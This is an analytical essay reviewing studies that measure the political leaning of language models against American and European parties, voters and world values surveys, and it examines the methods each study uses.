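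Taxing the rich is the weakest of the four examples. Americans regard it as a left-wing idea. In a late 2025 poll by YouGov and The Economist, 66% called "Taxes should be raised on the wealthy" a liberal statement and 10% called it conservative. Europeans are more willing to pay for public services. *Pan-European Pulse* (2026), a Politico and Cluster17 survey of 6,698 people in France, Italy, Spain, Germany, Poland and Belgium, found that 65% favoured spending significantly more on public transport even if taxes had to rise, with majorities in every country, from 56% in Belgium to 71% in Italy. In an older YouGov comparison, 53% of Americans put the right to keep one's earnings above the duty to contribute to public services, while Britons took the opposite view. The World Economic Forum's *These are the real differences between Americans and Europeans* (2016) describes a similar divide over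 whether the state should guarantee that nobody is in need.

None of these questions mentions the rich, however, and a European who accepts higher taxes for buses may still oppose a wealth tax. Taxing the rich remains disputed in Sweden, where voting advice applications before the 2026 election included questions on whether to introduce a wealth tax, raise the tax on capital and make the rich pay more. The designers of these applications look for questions that separate the parties, so a model that favours taxing the rich takes a side in Sweden, as it does in the United States.

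### Immigration, petrol cars and abortion

On immigration the usual comparison can run the other way. Politico and Cluster17 offered four statements:

| Country | Reduce immigration | Levels about right | Encourage immigration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | 63% | 28% | 9% |
| France | 55% | 33% | 12% |
| Germany | 46% | 36% | 18% |
| Poland | 43% | 52% | 5% |
| Spain | 40% | 42% | 18% |
| Italy | 39% | 38% | 23% |
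| All six | 46% | 38% | 16% |

(The first column adds together "reduced" and "drastically reduced".)

A model whose answers favour encouraging immigration is to the left of 84% of these Europeans and 95% of Poles. Even the answer "about right" is to the left of the middle respondent in France and Belgium.

YouGov (2026) found harsher views, with 52% to 63% of respondents in six countries agreeing that Europe has allowed too much immigration. But the statement also included the claim that European values and civilisation were at risk, so it isn't clear which part respondents agreed with.

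European party lines on migration differ from American ones too. According to another YouGov report, two prime ministers, Italy's right-wing Giorgia Meloni and Denmark's Mette Frederiksen, a Social Democrat, led European leaders in calling for changes to the European Convention on Human Rights that would make it easier to deport foreign criminals. In the United States, 71% of people call deporting illegal immigrants a conservative position. Still, Pew Research Center's *How Americans and Western Europeans compare*, based on surveys from 2017 and 2018, found that majorities on both sides of the Atlantic considered immigrants beneficial.

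Climate policy is also weaker evidence for the argument than one might expect. Only 42% of Politico and Cluster17's respondents support the EU's plan to end sales of new petrol and diesel cars by 2035, and the plan has no majority in any of the six countries. A model that endorses it is more progressive than the public in each of them, although the policy came from the EU's own institutions.

On abortion, the comparison depends on whether the question is about legality or the time limit. Western Europeans are more likely than Americans to want abortion to be legal, but many of their laws allow it on request only early in pregnancy. The limit is 90 days in Italy and 12 weeks from conception in Germany, where counselling is compulsory first. The US Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* in 2022 in a case over Mississippi's 15-week limit, which was later than either. A model's answer that 15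 weeks is too strict matches the Democrats' position and is more permissive than German or Italian law. The time limit alone is a poor measure of a law, though, because exceptions after the limit and public funding also determine who can get an abortion.

### American and European parties on one scale

Another way to test the claim is to compare the Democrats with European parties. If they would be centrist in Europe, a model close to them would probably be near the European centre too.

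Researchers at the Manifesto Project divide parties' election programmes into short statements and assign each to a category. Caliskan (2024) describes the resulting left-right index, known as RILE, which is in essence

RILE = % of statements in right-wing categories − % in left-wing categories

In 2019 The New York Times analysed the project's data with another technique, correspondence analysis, which derives the scale from how often each platform mentions each topic. *The Dems aren't the extremists fergawdsakes* (Digby's Blog, 2019) quotes the results. From 2000 to 2012 the Democrats' platforms were to the right of the median party's. The Democrats later moved left but stayed much closer to the centre than the Republicans. A passage in *What happened to America's political center of gravity?* (Hot Air, 2019) places the Republicans' 2016 platform far from Britain's Conservatives and Germany's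 Christian Democrats, and nearer to the far-right Alternative for Germany.

This is the best support for the European reading, but the scale measures what parties choose to talk about. The Republican score comes largely from emphasising traditional morality and a "national way of life", and a party can stress both without having unusual views on tax. The Times also acknowledged that the meaning of left and right differs between countries.

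Pippa Norris of Harvard instead asked experts to rate parties, in the Global Party Survey. *Trump's Republicans compared to the rest of the world's political parties* (Walker, 2020) reports that, on conventional left-right measures, the experts saw little difference between the Republicans and mainstream European conservatives, and placed some governing parties in Europe further right on economics. The Republicans differed much more on the rights of ethnic minorities and respect for liberal democracy. This result and the Times's can both be right, because the Times combined economic and cultural topics in one score while the experts judged them separately. But the choice between them affects where a model falls relative to European parties. If Republicans are ordinary conservatives on economics, a model well to their left on tax could also be well to the left of Europe's conservatives.

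People often cite a third dataset, V-Party, to support the claim that Republicans would be extreme in Europe. It covers 1,955 parties from 1970 to 2019. According to CRC 1342, a German research centre that took part, 665 experts rated the parties on 30 indicators. The V-Dem Institute's *New Global Data on Political Parties* compares the Republicans' rhetoric with that of Hungary's Fidesz and Turkey's AKP. The index behind that comparison measures illiberalism, such as demonising opponents and encouraging violence, so it doesn't show whether a model's views on health care or taxes are left-wing.

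All three comparisons also predate 2020, and both American parties have changed since.

The Astral Codex Ten post *Against "There Are Two X-Wing Parties"* objects to the claim that America has two right-wing parties, because the claim means nothing until someone specifies which centre they mean. It cites *Putting Within-Country Political Differences in (Global) Perspective* (Garcia-Rada and Norton, 2020), which compared American partisans with people in 39 countries on eight moral issues. In 70% of country pairs, the two populations differed more than Democrats and Republicans did. The blogger finds no consistent tendency in the data for both parties to fall on one side of world opinion, and knows of no equivalent data on economic issues. The case that Europe is more left-wing therefore rests mostly on welfare, guns and punishment, and it would be a mistake to extend it to every cultural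 dispute.

### Six models in the Swedish election

Sweden's election of 13 September 2026 allowed a direct test that did not rely on comparisons with American parties. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Mistral Large, a GPT chat model and Grok 4.3. Its 107 issues came mostly from three Swedish voting advice applications. The issues are a good guide to what Swedes argue about. None concerns the death penalty, abortion or gun laws, and the health questions include whether the state should subsidise dental care like other care, but not whether public health care should exist.

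The researchers combined each of the 107 issues with 77 writing tasks, such as an essay, a speech or a tweet, which they adapted from real requests to chatbots and translated into Swedish. Each combination came in three versions, one neutral, one arguing for the proposal and one arguing against it. This produced 24,717 prompts per model and 148,302 texts in all, of which 146,350 were usable. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, classified the texts. The researchers haven't finished a planned check of 540 of its classifications against those of human coders.

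The comparison with parties uses only the neutral prompts. A text that argues only for the proposal scores +2, one that mostly favours it +1, a balanced one 0, and opposing texts −1 or −2. The average over the tasks is the model's position on the issue. The voting advice applications supply the parties' positions, which are −2, −1, +1 or +2, with no zero. For the 97 issues where every party has a position,

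distance = average of |model's position − party's position|

A distance of 0 would mean complete agreement and 4 complete opposition. For instance, Grok's answers on whether Sweden should introduce a third legal gender averaged −0.46, which is 1.54 from the Social Democrats' position of −2 and 2.46 from the Left Party's position of +2.

| Party, roughly from left to right | Claude | DeepSeek | Gemini | Mistral | GPT | Grok |
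|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left Party | 1.72 | 1.72 | 1.73 | 1.71 | 1.78 | 1.92 |
| Greens | 1.54 | 1.51 | 1.55 | 1.50 | 1.61 | 1.73 |
| Social Democrats | 1.48 | 1.45 | 1.49 | 1.45 | 1.52 | 1.49 |
| Centre Party | 1.54 | 1.58 | 1.54 | 1.54 | 1.52 | 1.66 |
| Liberals | 1.57 | 1.57 | 1.57 | 1.55 | 1.56 | 1.55 |
| Moderates | 1.60 | 1.60 | 1.58 | 1.59 | 1.56 | 1.49 |
| Christian Democrats | 1.79 | 1.82 | 1.79 | 1.81 | 1.72 | 1.69 |
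| Sweden Democrats | 1.72 | 1.75 | 1.71 | 1.74 | 1.68 | 1.57 |

In *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), Chalmers University of Technology's press release about the study, Bruinsma says that the models often end up "somewhere towards the middle" of Swedish politics. The distances between models and parties give this some support, since Claude is exactly as far from the Left Party as from the nationalist Sweden Democrats. But these distances don't show whether a model is to the left or right of a party, and the researchers didn't place the models on a left-right line, so the claim about the middle is an inference from which parties are near.

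The Swedish news site Dagens PS went further. The headline of Karlgren (2026), in *Forskare*, calls the chatbots "centerpartister" (Centre Party supporters), although the Centre Party wasn't the closest party to any of the six.

The Social Democrats, Sweden's largest party and the leader of the left bloc, were the closest party to all six models. However, GPT was less than 0.001 closer to them than to the Centre Party, and Grok was only about 0.002 closer to them than to the Moderates. Closeness to the Social Democrats also doesn't imply social liberalism, because the party has moved right on crime and opposes a third legal gender as firmly as the Sweden Democrats do. The five models other than Grok averaged +0.83 in favour of a third legal gender.

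### What a non-significant difference means

Eight parties make 28 pairs, so for each model there are 28 differences in distance to test. With that many tests, one or two will probably look significant by chance. Bruinsma and colleagues therefore applied the Holm correction, which requires stronger evidence as the number of tests grows. At the usual 5% level, the smallest of the 28 p-values must be below 0.05/28, or about 0.0018, for any difference to count as significant. No model had a difference that met this threshold. The researchers rightly conclude that the data do not establish a Social Democratic alignment.

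It doesn't follow that the models are neutral. A difference can fail the test because it is zero, or because 97 issues are too few to measure it precisely. Grok's results suggest that precision is a problem. Grok is 0.43 further from the Left Party than from the Moderates, and the researchers describe its texts as distinctly conservative on migration, crime and gender, yet this gap didn't pass the test. A test that misses a gap of 0.43 can't rule out one of 0.12, which is how much further Claude is from the Moderates than from the Social Democrats. To show neutrality, the researchers would have to decide in advance the largest gap that wouldn't matter, and then show that the true gap is very unlikely to exceed it.

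The published distances hint at a mild lean towards the opposition in four models. On average, Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and Mistral are each about 0.1 closer to the four opposition parties than to the three governing parties and their ally, the Sweden Democrats. GPT is only 0.02 closer to the opposition, and Grok is about 0.13 closer to the government's side. The four models' results are not independent, because the models all answered the same questions and write similar texts.

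The prompts are a more serious weakness. The paper's example of a neutral prompt is a request for an argumentative essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro, which encourages a model to argue in favour. No model opposed any of the 107 proposals in most of the texts it wrote from neutral prompts, although the proposals differ in political direction. On average, the five models other than Grok favoured both a third legal gender and the repeal of the Gender Recognition Act, and mildly favoured prison sentences for children.

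Suppose a model had no politics at all and simply scored a mildly positive c, between 0 and 1, on every issue. Its distance to a party would be

distance = s − c × (a − d)

where s is the average strength of the party's positions (between 1 and 2), a is the share of proposals it agrees with and d the share it rejects. This model would be closest to a party that holds mild positions and agrees with most proposals. If c were 0, as for a perfectly balanced writer, only mildness would count. GPT comes nearest to that case, since balanced texts were the majority on 77 of the 107 issues. All the distances in the table lie between 1 and 2, the same range that a perfectly balanced writer would produce, so some of the apparent closeness to the middle may come from the scoring.

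This problem affects comparisons between models less, because every model received the same prompts. Grok supported repealing the Gender Recognition Act much more strongly than the other models did but opposed a third legal gender, which the others favoured, so a habit of agreeing can't explain both differences.

Bruinsma and colleagues suggest that Sweden's more left-wing politics explains why their result differs from that of a similar American study by Röttger and colleagues, in which every model leaned towards the Democrats. That is plausible, but the number of parties also matters. In a two-party country, even a slight lean puts a model closer to one party than the other. If Sweden had only the centre-left Social Democrats and the Moderates, five of the six models would be closer to the Social Democrats, and Grok would be almost equally close to both. The direction would be the same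 as in America, although the gaps are small and statistically uncertain.

The University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) describes a Danish test that recorded the political direction of chatbots' answers. The researchers gave chatbots statements from the candidate tests for Denmark's 2022 and 2026 elections and placed the answers on an economic axis and a libertarian-authoritarian one. They concluded that chatbots are biased and that people should not use them for political advice.

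## The view that the left lean appears in every country tested

Most tests outside the United States have given clearer results than the Swedish one. When researchers compare language models with the parties of Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain or Britain, the models usually agree more with the left than with the right. Several researchers conclude that changing the country changes the size of the lean but not its direction. If they are right, the American results can't be explained only by models holding views that are centrist in Europe but left-wing in the United States.

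### Germany and the Wahl-O-Mat

Germany's Federal Agency for Civic Education publishes a new Wahl-O-Mat before each major election. The possible answers are "agree", "neutral" and "disagree". The agreement score works like the one Wightman and colleagues use, except that opposite answers score 0. Each pair of opposite answers therefore lowers the total by 1/38, or about 2.6 percentage points.

Hartmann, Schwenzow and Witte (2023), in *The political ideology of conversational AI*, gave ChatGPT the statements from the 2021 German federal election soon after the chatbot's release. It agreed most with the Greens (72.4%) and the Left Party (67.1%), and least with the far-right Alternative for Germany, or AfD (38.2%). The Christian Democrats scored 55.3%. The gap between them and the Greens equals only 6.5 of the 38 statements, so a different choice of statements could have shrunk it considerably.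 However, a habit of agreeing with whatever the prompt proposes doesn't explain the gap, because it widened when the researchers negated the prompts. The Greens and the Left Party then tied at 75%, and the Christian Democrats fell to 47.4%.

The Dutch equivalent, the StemWijzer, ranked the parties in a similar order, with GreenLeft first. But ChatGPT was further from the liberal parties in the Netherlands than in Germany. Hartmann and colleagues attribute this to the strength of liberalism in Dutch politics, which makes the chatbot look less liberal by comparison. This fits the view that the country affects the size of a lean more than its direction.

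They also tried to compare ChatGPT with German voters. They divided each party's agreement score by the sum of all six parties' scores, treated the result as a vote share and subtracted the real one. The Left Party came out 13.7 points too high, the largest deviation. However, a respondent who agreed equally with all six parties would give each one 16.7% under this method, and the Left Party's real share of the six-party vote was only about 5.3%. So 11.4 of the 13.7 points reflect how small the party was, and only the other 2.3 reflect ChatGPT's answers.

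*Assessing Political Bias in Large Language Models* (Rettenberger, Reischl and Schutera, 2024) has a worse version of the same problem. It tested five open models from Meta and Mistral on the Wahl-O-Mat for the 2024 European election. In German, Llama 3 70B agreed 88.2% with the Greens and 21.1% with the AfD. The smaller models showed weaker preferences, and one answered "neutral" so consistently in English that the Wahl-O-Mat couldn't score it. The University of Copenhagen (2024) similarly reports that Meta's Llama was closer to the European Parliament's Greens and Social Democrats than to its centre-right or far-right groups.

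Rettenberger and colleagues also converted the average scores into seats in the European Parliament, and gave 280 of 720 to the Greens' group. That total is large mainly because the group covers five of the 14 German parties in the comparison: the Greens, Volt, the Pirates, the ecological ÖDP and the satirical Die PARTEI. If all parties had equal scores, each would get about 51 seats and the five together 257, or about 230 if Die PARTEI, whose members had split between two groups, counts half. The Social Democrats got 51 seats, the same as they would with equal scores. The AfD got 29, which is much clearer evidence of a lean.

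Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025), in *Large Means Left*, used the Wahl-O-Mat for the February 2025 federal election to give each model a single left-right score. They placed the parties in their Bundestag seating order, from the Left Party at −1 through the Social Democrats at −0.5, the Greens at 0 and the Christian Democrats at 0.5 to the AfD at 1. A model's score is the average of these positions, weighted by its agreement with each party. Every model scored left of zero, by 13.5% on average in German and 15% in English. Larger models leaned further left, from 9% for those with 7 or 8 billion parameters to 22% for the largest. A model from the Chinese company DeepSeek scored in the middle of the field, so Exler and colleagues found no sign that a model's country of origin mattered.

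Zero is an odd centre for this scale because it is where the Greens sit, so a model that agreed only with the Greens would count as perfectly centrist. A respondent who agreed equally with all five parties would also score zero, but the German electorate is far from that point. Exler and colleagues put the real Bundestag 37% to the right of zero, although their formula gives about 21% with the official seat numbers (64, 120, 85, 208 and 152, from left to right). With either figure, the models are further left of the elected parliament than of zero.

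Adding the two distances would still be wrong. A parliament in which the Left Party held all the seats would score exactly −100%, but a model that copied every Left Party answer would score far from −100%, because it would share many answers with the Social Democrats and Greens, and some with the right.

In *A Cautionary Tale About "Neutrally" Informative AI Tools*, Dormuth, Franke and colleagues (2025) report the highest agreement with the left. They put the 2025 Wahl-O-Mat statements to three models five times each and used the tool's option of counting some statements double. The table compares their results with Hartmann and colleagues' older ones, based on the 2021 statements, and with the parties' shares of the 2025 vote.

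| Party | ChatGPT, early 2023 | GPT-4o | DeepSeek V3 | DeepSeek R1 (smaller version) | Vote, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left Party | 67.1% | 80.7% | 77.5% | 70.2% | 8.8% |
| Greens | 72.4% | 79.6% | 84.8% | 73.6% | 11.6% |
| Social Democrats | 64.5% | 75.3% | 86.3% | 68.1% | 16.4% |
| BSW | – | 65.1% | 67.5% | 56.8% | 5.0% |
| Free Democrats | 55.3% | 40.6% | 43.5% | 51.9% | 4.3% |
| Christian Democrats | 55.3% | 47.5% | 45.2% | 49.4% | 28.5% |
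| AfD | 38.2% | 26.9% | 25.4% | 32.2% | 20.8% |

Averaged over the three newer models, agreement is above 75% for the Left Party, Greens and Social Democrats, below 50% for the Christian Democrats and Free Democrats, and 28% for the AfD. (Dormuth and colleagues give the AfD 33% in their text, but the three scores don't average to that.) The BSW, which combines left-wing economics with restrictive views on migration, falls in between. The Greens lead the Christian Democrats by 32 points, or about 12 of the 38 statements. Only a very different questionnaire would remove a gap that large.

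The prompts are a weaker part of the evidence because some answers may partly reflect how the models portray a typical person. DeepSeek V3 first replied that it was neutral because an AI has no opinions, and the researchers got explicit answers only by telling it to assume the role of a voter. They sometimes had to tell GPT-4o to behave like a human. But the smaller version of DeepSeek R1 answered without being assigned a role, and it also leaned left, though less strongly.

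A model's advice does not necessarily lean the same way as its own answers. In *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, Atkinson and Saproza (2026) had a language model recommend parties to voters and compared its recommendations with those of a standard method that matches people to parties on the issues they care about. The model recommended the AfD about 1.5 times as often as the standard method did and hardly ever recommended the Left Party or the BSW, which is the opposite of what one would expect from the table above.

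### Voting in three parliaments

Thirty-eight statements are a small sample of politics, and someone has to choose them. In *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026) avoided both problems by collecting every motion a parliament voted on over several years. They removed each motion's preamble, which often argues for it, and kept only the demand for action. They then told each model to vote for or against. On Spanish motions, models could also abstain, as Spanish deputies can. They tested eight general models, one Norwegian model and one Spanish model. All are small or old by the standards of 2026, and GPT-4o mini is among the strongest.

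A model's votes can be compared directly with a party's by counting how often they match. To put models and parties on one map, the researchers used the Chapel Hill Expert Survey, in which political scientists rate European parties on two scales from 0 to 10. One scale runs from economic left to right, and the other from green, alternative and libertarian views to traditional, authoritarian and nationalist ones.

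The experts have never rated a language model, so Chen and colleagues had to predict the ratings from votes. They used a method called partial least squares regression, which looks for voting patterns that go together with the experts' scores. In outline, it produces a formula for each scale:

position = constant + sum of (weight of motion × vote on motion)

A vote for a motion counts as +1 and a vote against it as −1. A motion that economically left-wing parties support and right-wing parties oppose gets a weight that moves its supporters to the left. The researchers estimated the weights from the parties alone, then applied them to the models' votes. As a check, they left out one party at a time and predicted its position from the others. The votes accounted for 81% to 97% of the variation in the experts' scores.

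| | Netherlands | Norway | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motions | 2,701 (2022–2024) | 10,584 (2018–2024) | 2,480 (2016–2025) |
| Parties | 15 | 9 | 10 |
| Votes match most often | Socialist Party, Party for the Animals, GreenLeft–Labour, DENK | Red Party, Socialist Left, Greens | Left-wing parties |
| Votes match least often | Party for Freedom, Forum for Democracy | Conservatives, Progress Party | People's Party, Vox |
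| Position on the map | Centre-left on economics, near the Christian Democrats on social questions | Near Labour and the parties to its left | Between the moderate left and the centre |

The matching votes support the claim of a constant direction, but the map supports it less clearly. On the Dutch social scale, the models score 5 to 6, close to the Christian Democrats and the Christian Union, while GreenLeft–Labour, the Party for the Animals, Volt and the social-liberal D66 score 1 to 2. These scores are hard to reconcile with Chen and colleagues' conclusion that the models are socially progressive in all three countries.

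One possible reason is that the formula works less well for models than for parties, whose members vote together and fairly predictably. If a model votes with the left on one social question and with the right on the next, the weights cancel out and its score falls in the middle, even if none of its views are centrist. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), a study of American politics, found that moderate averages hid strong positions in both directions. A model that voted at random would probably also end up near the middle.

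Yes-saying is a concern here, as it was in the Swedish test. A model that supported every motion would match each party exactly as often as that party votes in favour, and opposition parties often support more motions than governing ones do. The four Dutch parties at the top of the list were all in opposition. But Forum for Democracy, at the bottom, was too, so yes-saying can't be the whole explanation. The researchers reworded their instructions, which rarely changed the larger models' votes, but they didn't reverse the motions the way Hartmann and colleagues reversed their prompts.

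A further experiment avoids most of these problems. Chen and colleagues showed the models the same motions again and named a party as the sponsor, going through every party in turn. For each party, they calculated

bias = (average support with the party named − average support with no party named) × 100%

where support is 1 for a vote in favour and 0 for a vote against. If naming a party turned 80 of 1,000 votes from "for" to "against" and 20 the other way, its score would be −6%. Since the text of the motion stays the same, neither the choice of motions nor a habit of saying yes can explain why one party's name costs more support than another's.

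The names of right-wing parties reduced support the most in all three countries, especially clearly in GPT-4o mini. Some weaker models were exceptions: Mistral-7B became less favourable to nearly all Norwegian parties, Llama 2 7B became more favourable to parties of many kinds, and the Norwegian model became less favourable to both the far-left Red Party and the Conservatives. The experiment is good evidence of a reaction to party names, which isn't quite the same as a left-wing view on policy. A model may have been trained on mostly critical coverage of Vox and still support some of its proposals.

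### Policy advice for Brussels and London

Before his American work, which counts congressional phrases, Rozado published a European report, *The Politics of AI* (2024), for the British think tank the Centre for Policy Studies. He tested 24 models and found left-leaning answers in almost every category for 23 of them. The exception was a model deliberately trained to be right-wing.

For *An Analysis of AI Political Preferences from a European Perspective*, Rozado asked each language model for 30 policy recommendations for the EU on each of 20 topics, 14,400 in all, and did the same for the United Kingdom. He then used GPT-4o mini to label their political leaning. In both sets, more than 80% of the recommendations contained left-leaning proposals. On housing, the chatbots favoured terms such as "social housing" and "rent control", while Rozado's RightwingGPT wrote about developers and supply.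 "Nuclear energy" was not among the chatbots' most frequent terms on energy.

The labels depend on where GPT-4o mini puts the centre, so writing "for the EU" in the prompt doesn't make the yardstick European. Rozado also had no recommendations by European politicians or voters to compare with the models'. A commenter on his article argued that people on the left are more inclined to tell governments what to do, so any request for policy recommendations will draw on mostly left-wing writing. That would produce a left lean in every country, but the lean would result from the task as much as from the model.

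Rozado also measured how warmly the chatbots wrote about politicians, parties and ideologies from the 15 most populous European countries. The scores run from −1 (negative) to +1 (positive).

| Subject | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| National leaders, 2000–2022 | +0.48 | +0.36 |
| Largest parties | +0.71 | +0.15 |
| Mainstream ideologies | +0.79 | +0.24 |
| Extreme ideologies | +0.06 | −0.77 |

The gap between leaders is small, and its direction varies from country to country. Most heads of government come from mainstream parties, whereas a list of a country's six largest parties often includes one on the radical right. Some of the 0.56-point gap between parties may therefore be hostility to the radical right. *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification* (2025) also found that negativity towards far-right politicians was the most consistent bias across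 languages, though Llama 3 8B in Arabic was an exception. But hostility to the radical right can't explain all of Rozado's results, because the chatbots also wrote much more positively about mainstream left-wing ideologies than about mainstream right-wing ones.

### Democrats, Lula and Labour

*More human than human* (Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rodrigues, 2023) is a common source for the claim that ChatGPT leans left across continents. In spring 2023, the researchers gave GPT-3.5 the Political Compass's 62 propositions 100 times, in random order. They then told it to answer as an average Democrat or Republican, and calculated the correlation between those answers and its default ones. A correlation of 1 means the two sets rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means no relation.

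The default answers correlated at 0.96 with those of the imagined Democrat and at −0.12 with those of the imagined Republican. They correlated at 0.97 with those of an imagined supporter of President Lula in Brazil and at 0.98 with those of an imagined Labour supporter in Britain. The correlations with imagined supporters of Jair Bolsonaro and of the British Conservatives were more negative than the correlation with the imagined Republican.

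Motoki and colleagues compared ChatGPT's own answers with those it gave while imitating partisans, and surveyed no real Brazilians or Britons. Its answers as a Lula supporter and as a Labour supporter correlated with its own at 0.97 and 0.98, so they must have correlated with each other at about 0.9 or more. This suggests that the two imitations gave much the same answers to 62 questions about economics, sex, religion and authority. Real supporters would probably differ more, especially on religion.

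A correlation also doesn't measure how extreme the answers are. ChatGPT's default answers correlated almost as well with its answers as a "radical" Democrat (0.94) as with its answers as an average one. The experiment shows that ChatGPT's defaults resemble what it writes when it plays a left-wing partisan, and that the country in the prompt hardly changes this, but it doesn't measure how far ChatGPT was from the Brazilian public. A follow-up, *Assessing political bias and value misalignment in generative artificial intelligence* (Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rangel, 2025), used a real population as its yardstick and found a mismatch with the average American.

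### Beyond Europe and North America

Evidence from the rest of the world is thin, and much of it comes from tests of something other than the models' own opinions.

The largest test was in Japan. Miyazaki and Hall (2026), in *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, asked five models for voting advice during the 2026 Lower House election, using 36,300 invented voters. When the voter expressed no political views, three of the models most often recommended the conservative Liberal Democratic Party (LDP), in 41% to 50% of cases. The other two refused more than half the time. When the voter opposed amending the constitution, recommendations for the Communist Party rose by 37 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model, although other left-wing parties took the same position.

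Miyazaki and Hall attribute the Communists' advantage to the sources available online. The party runs an open website and newspaper, which the models often wrongly treated as independent journalism, while major Japanese news outlets block AI companies' crawlers. The LDP's advantage among voters without stated views doesn't prove that the models are conservative either. The LDP is the country's dominant party, so it is the safest guess when the model has almost no information about a voter. Still, the models didn't favour the left on this task, so anyone who says that they do so everywhere needs to specify the task.

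The clearest case of two models erring in opposite directions is from South Korea. Kang (2026), in *Diagnosing Korean-Language LLM Political Bias via Census-Grounded Agent Simulation*, built artificial voters from census data and had models vote on their behalf. With a basic prompt, 97% of the moderate voters chose progressive candidates, which would make a conservative victory practically impossible. Instructions designed to reduce the bias lowered this to 59%. In the 2025 presidential race, Alibaba's Qwen3 overstated the progressive side by 11.8 points, while EXAONE, from the Korean company LG, erred by 17.2 points towards the conservatives. These are errors in predicting how Koreans vote, and a model could make them regardless of how it answers political questions itself.

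*Beyond Western Politics* (2025) examined which parties and leaders six models associate with good and bad qualities, and found a weaker overall skew in India than in the United States. Among American leaders, 93% of the results for Democrats were positive, against 6.2% for Republicans. The BJP, India's governing Hindu nationalist party, drew both the most positive and the most negative associations of any Indian party, so the Indian results don't divide neatly between left and right.

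*Framing Political Bias in Multilingual LLMs Across Pakistani Languages* (2025) reports a liberal lean that is strongest in English. Its measures include the Political Compass, which uses the same midpoint for every country. The same limitation applies to *Bias Beyond Borders* (2026), which used the Compass in languages including Hindi, Japanese, Korean, Swahili and Xhosa. Translating the test into Swahili, for example, doesn't adjust the midpoint to the opinions of Tanzanians.

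The main evidence for Latin America is Motoki and colleagues' imagined Brazilians. Africa is the largest gap, since none of the evidence above compares a model with the parties or voters of an African country. Chen and colleagues mention work on African settings among the few studies of individual countries outside the United States, but say these studies are generally small.

### Parties are not voters

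The European results rest mostly on parties, and a party's position can be a poor guide to what its voters think. Suppose a country has a left party and a right party that disagree on taxes, health and housing. 40% of voters side with the left party on all three issues. The other 60% fall into three equal groups. Each group sides with the left on one issue, a different one for each group, and with the right on the other two. If people vote for the party they agree with most often, the right wins by 60% to 40%, even though 60% of voters side with the left on each issue.

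A model that held the majority view on all three issues would agree with the losing party on every issue and with the governing party on none. A voting advice application would place it far to the left of parliament, even though no other set of answers would be closer to public opinion. Real electorates are less clear-cut, but the example shows that a model can lean left relative to parties while matching the views of voters.

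A model can also agree with a country's government but not with much of its public. One that opposes the death penalty shares the position of every government in the European Union, but about half of Czechs disagree with it.

Weighting parties by their votes is a partial remedy, and in Germany it makes the left lean look larger. The three parties that Dormuth and colleagues' models agreed with more than 75% of the time won 37% of the vote in 2025, while the three they agreed with less than 50% of the time won 54%. Weighting by votes lowers the models' average agreement with the seven parties from 59% to 55%. But this weighting assumes that every Christian Democratic voter shares all 38 of the party's positions. For a better estimate, the researchers would need voters' own answers to the same statements.

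*Unveiling Biases in AI* (2025) comes closer to that. The study asked ChatGPT to place itself on a left-right scale and to answer 16 questions on subjects such as inequality, civil rights and the environment. It then compared ChatGPT's placement with where European Social Survey respondents who gave similar answers had placed themselves. By that measure, ChatGPT was further left than it described itself, and clearly away from the centre. This is better evidence of a lean relative to European voters than any of the party comparisons, though it depends on what respondents in different countries mean when they call themselves left-wing.

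The type of question can matter as much as whether models are compared with parties or voters. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) found that models were to the left of the Swiss parliament on a questionnaire but closest to the centrist parties on real referendums.

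## Measured against many countries: more secular and liberal than most people

Researchers can compare a model with political parties only where someone has documented the party system, which is one reason there is so little evidence from Africa and much of Asia. Values surveys cover many more countries. Researchers who use them to compare language models with dozens of populations at once mostly find the models near the secular and liberal edge of human opinion, and The Economist found some models beyond it. Answers that would be ordinary among American Democrats or Swedes are unusual by that standard.

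### How a model gets a place on the cultural map

The latest wave of the WVS has 290 questions, but the cultural map uses only ten measures, five for each axis. Two of the ten combine several questions. The table lists the answers that move a respondent towards the secular end of one axis or the self-expression end of the other.

| Towards secular values | Towards self-expression values |
|---|---|
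| God is not important in my life | Most people can be trusted |
| Abortion can be justified | Homosexuality can be justified |
| I am not very proud of my nationality | I have signed a petition, or might |
| More respect for authority would be a bad thing | I am happy |
| Children should learn independence and determination more than obedience and religious faith | Free speech and a say in government matter more than order and stable prices |

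Researchers first turn each answer into a standardised distance, z, from the average of all respondents. Next they use principal component analysis, a technique that finds the weighted sums of the measures that capture the most variation. They keep two of these sums and rotate them so that each measure counts mainly towards one axis. In outline,

position on an axis = sum of (weight of measure × standardised answer)

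A country's position is the average of its respondents' positions. To place a model, researchers put its ten answers into the same formula, using the weights they calculated from human answers. The formula doesn't restrict a model to the range of the countries, so a model can land on a part of the map that has no countries.

Some of the questions, such as whether respondents are proud of their nationality or have signed a petition, make little sense for a language model, so its answers depend heavily on how the researcher asks. In *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2024) told the models to respond as an average human being. A model that followed this instruction well would land near the middle of the map, regardless of how it answers without an assigned role.

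### The Economist's test of 25 models

On 25 June 2026 The Economist published *AI models' values are very different from most people's*. Its journalists had put WVS questions in English to 25 leading models, including ones from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Nearly all the models landed in the self-expression half of the map, and most of those were also in the secular half.

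Two models were further towards self-expression than Sweden, the country furthest in that direction. Il Post's *I chatbot sono moderatamente progressisti*, an Italian news report, identifies them as Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Flash. Newstream's *The Economist zkoumal hodnoty modelů umělé inteligence*, a Czech report, puts "several" models beyond Sweden. But the investor Tunguz, who also describes the chart, names the same two models as the furthest out, which fits Il Post's count better.

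On the other axis, Newstream reports that a DeepSeek model was the most secular of all and that the GPT models were more secular than Japan, the most secular country. It also quotes The Economist's summary that the models' answers are often more extreme than the average respondent's in every country surveyed.

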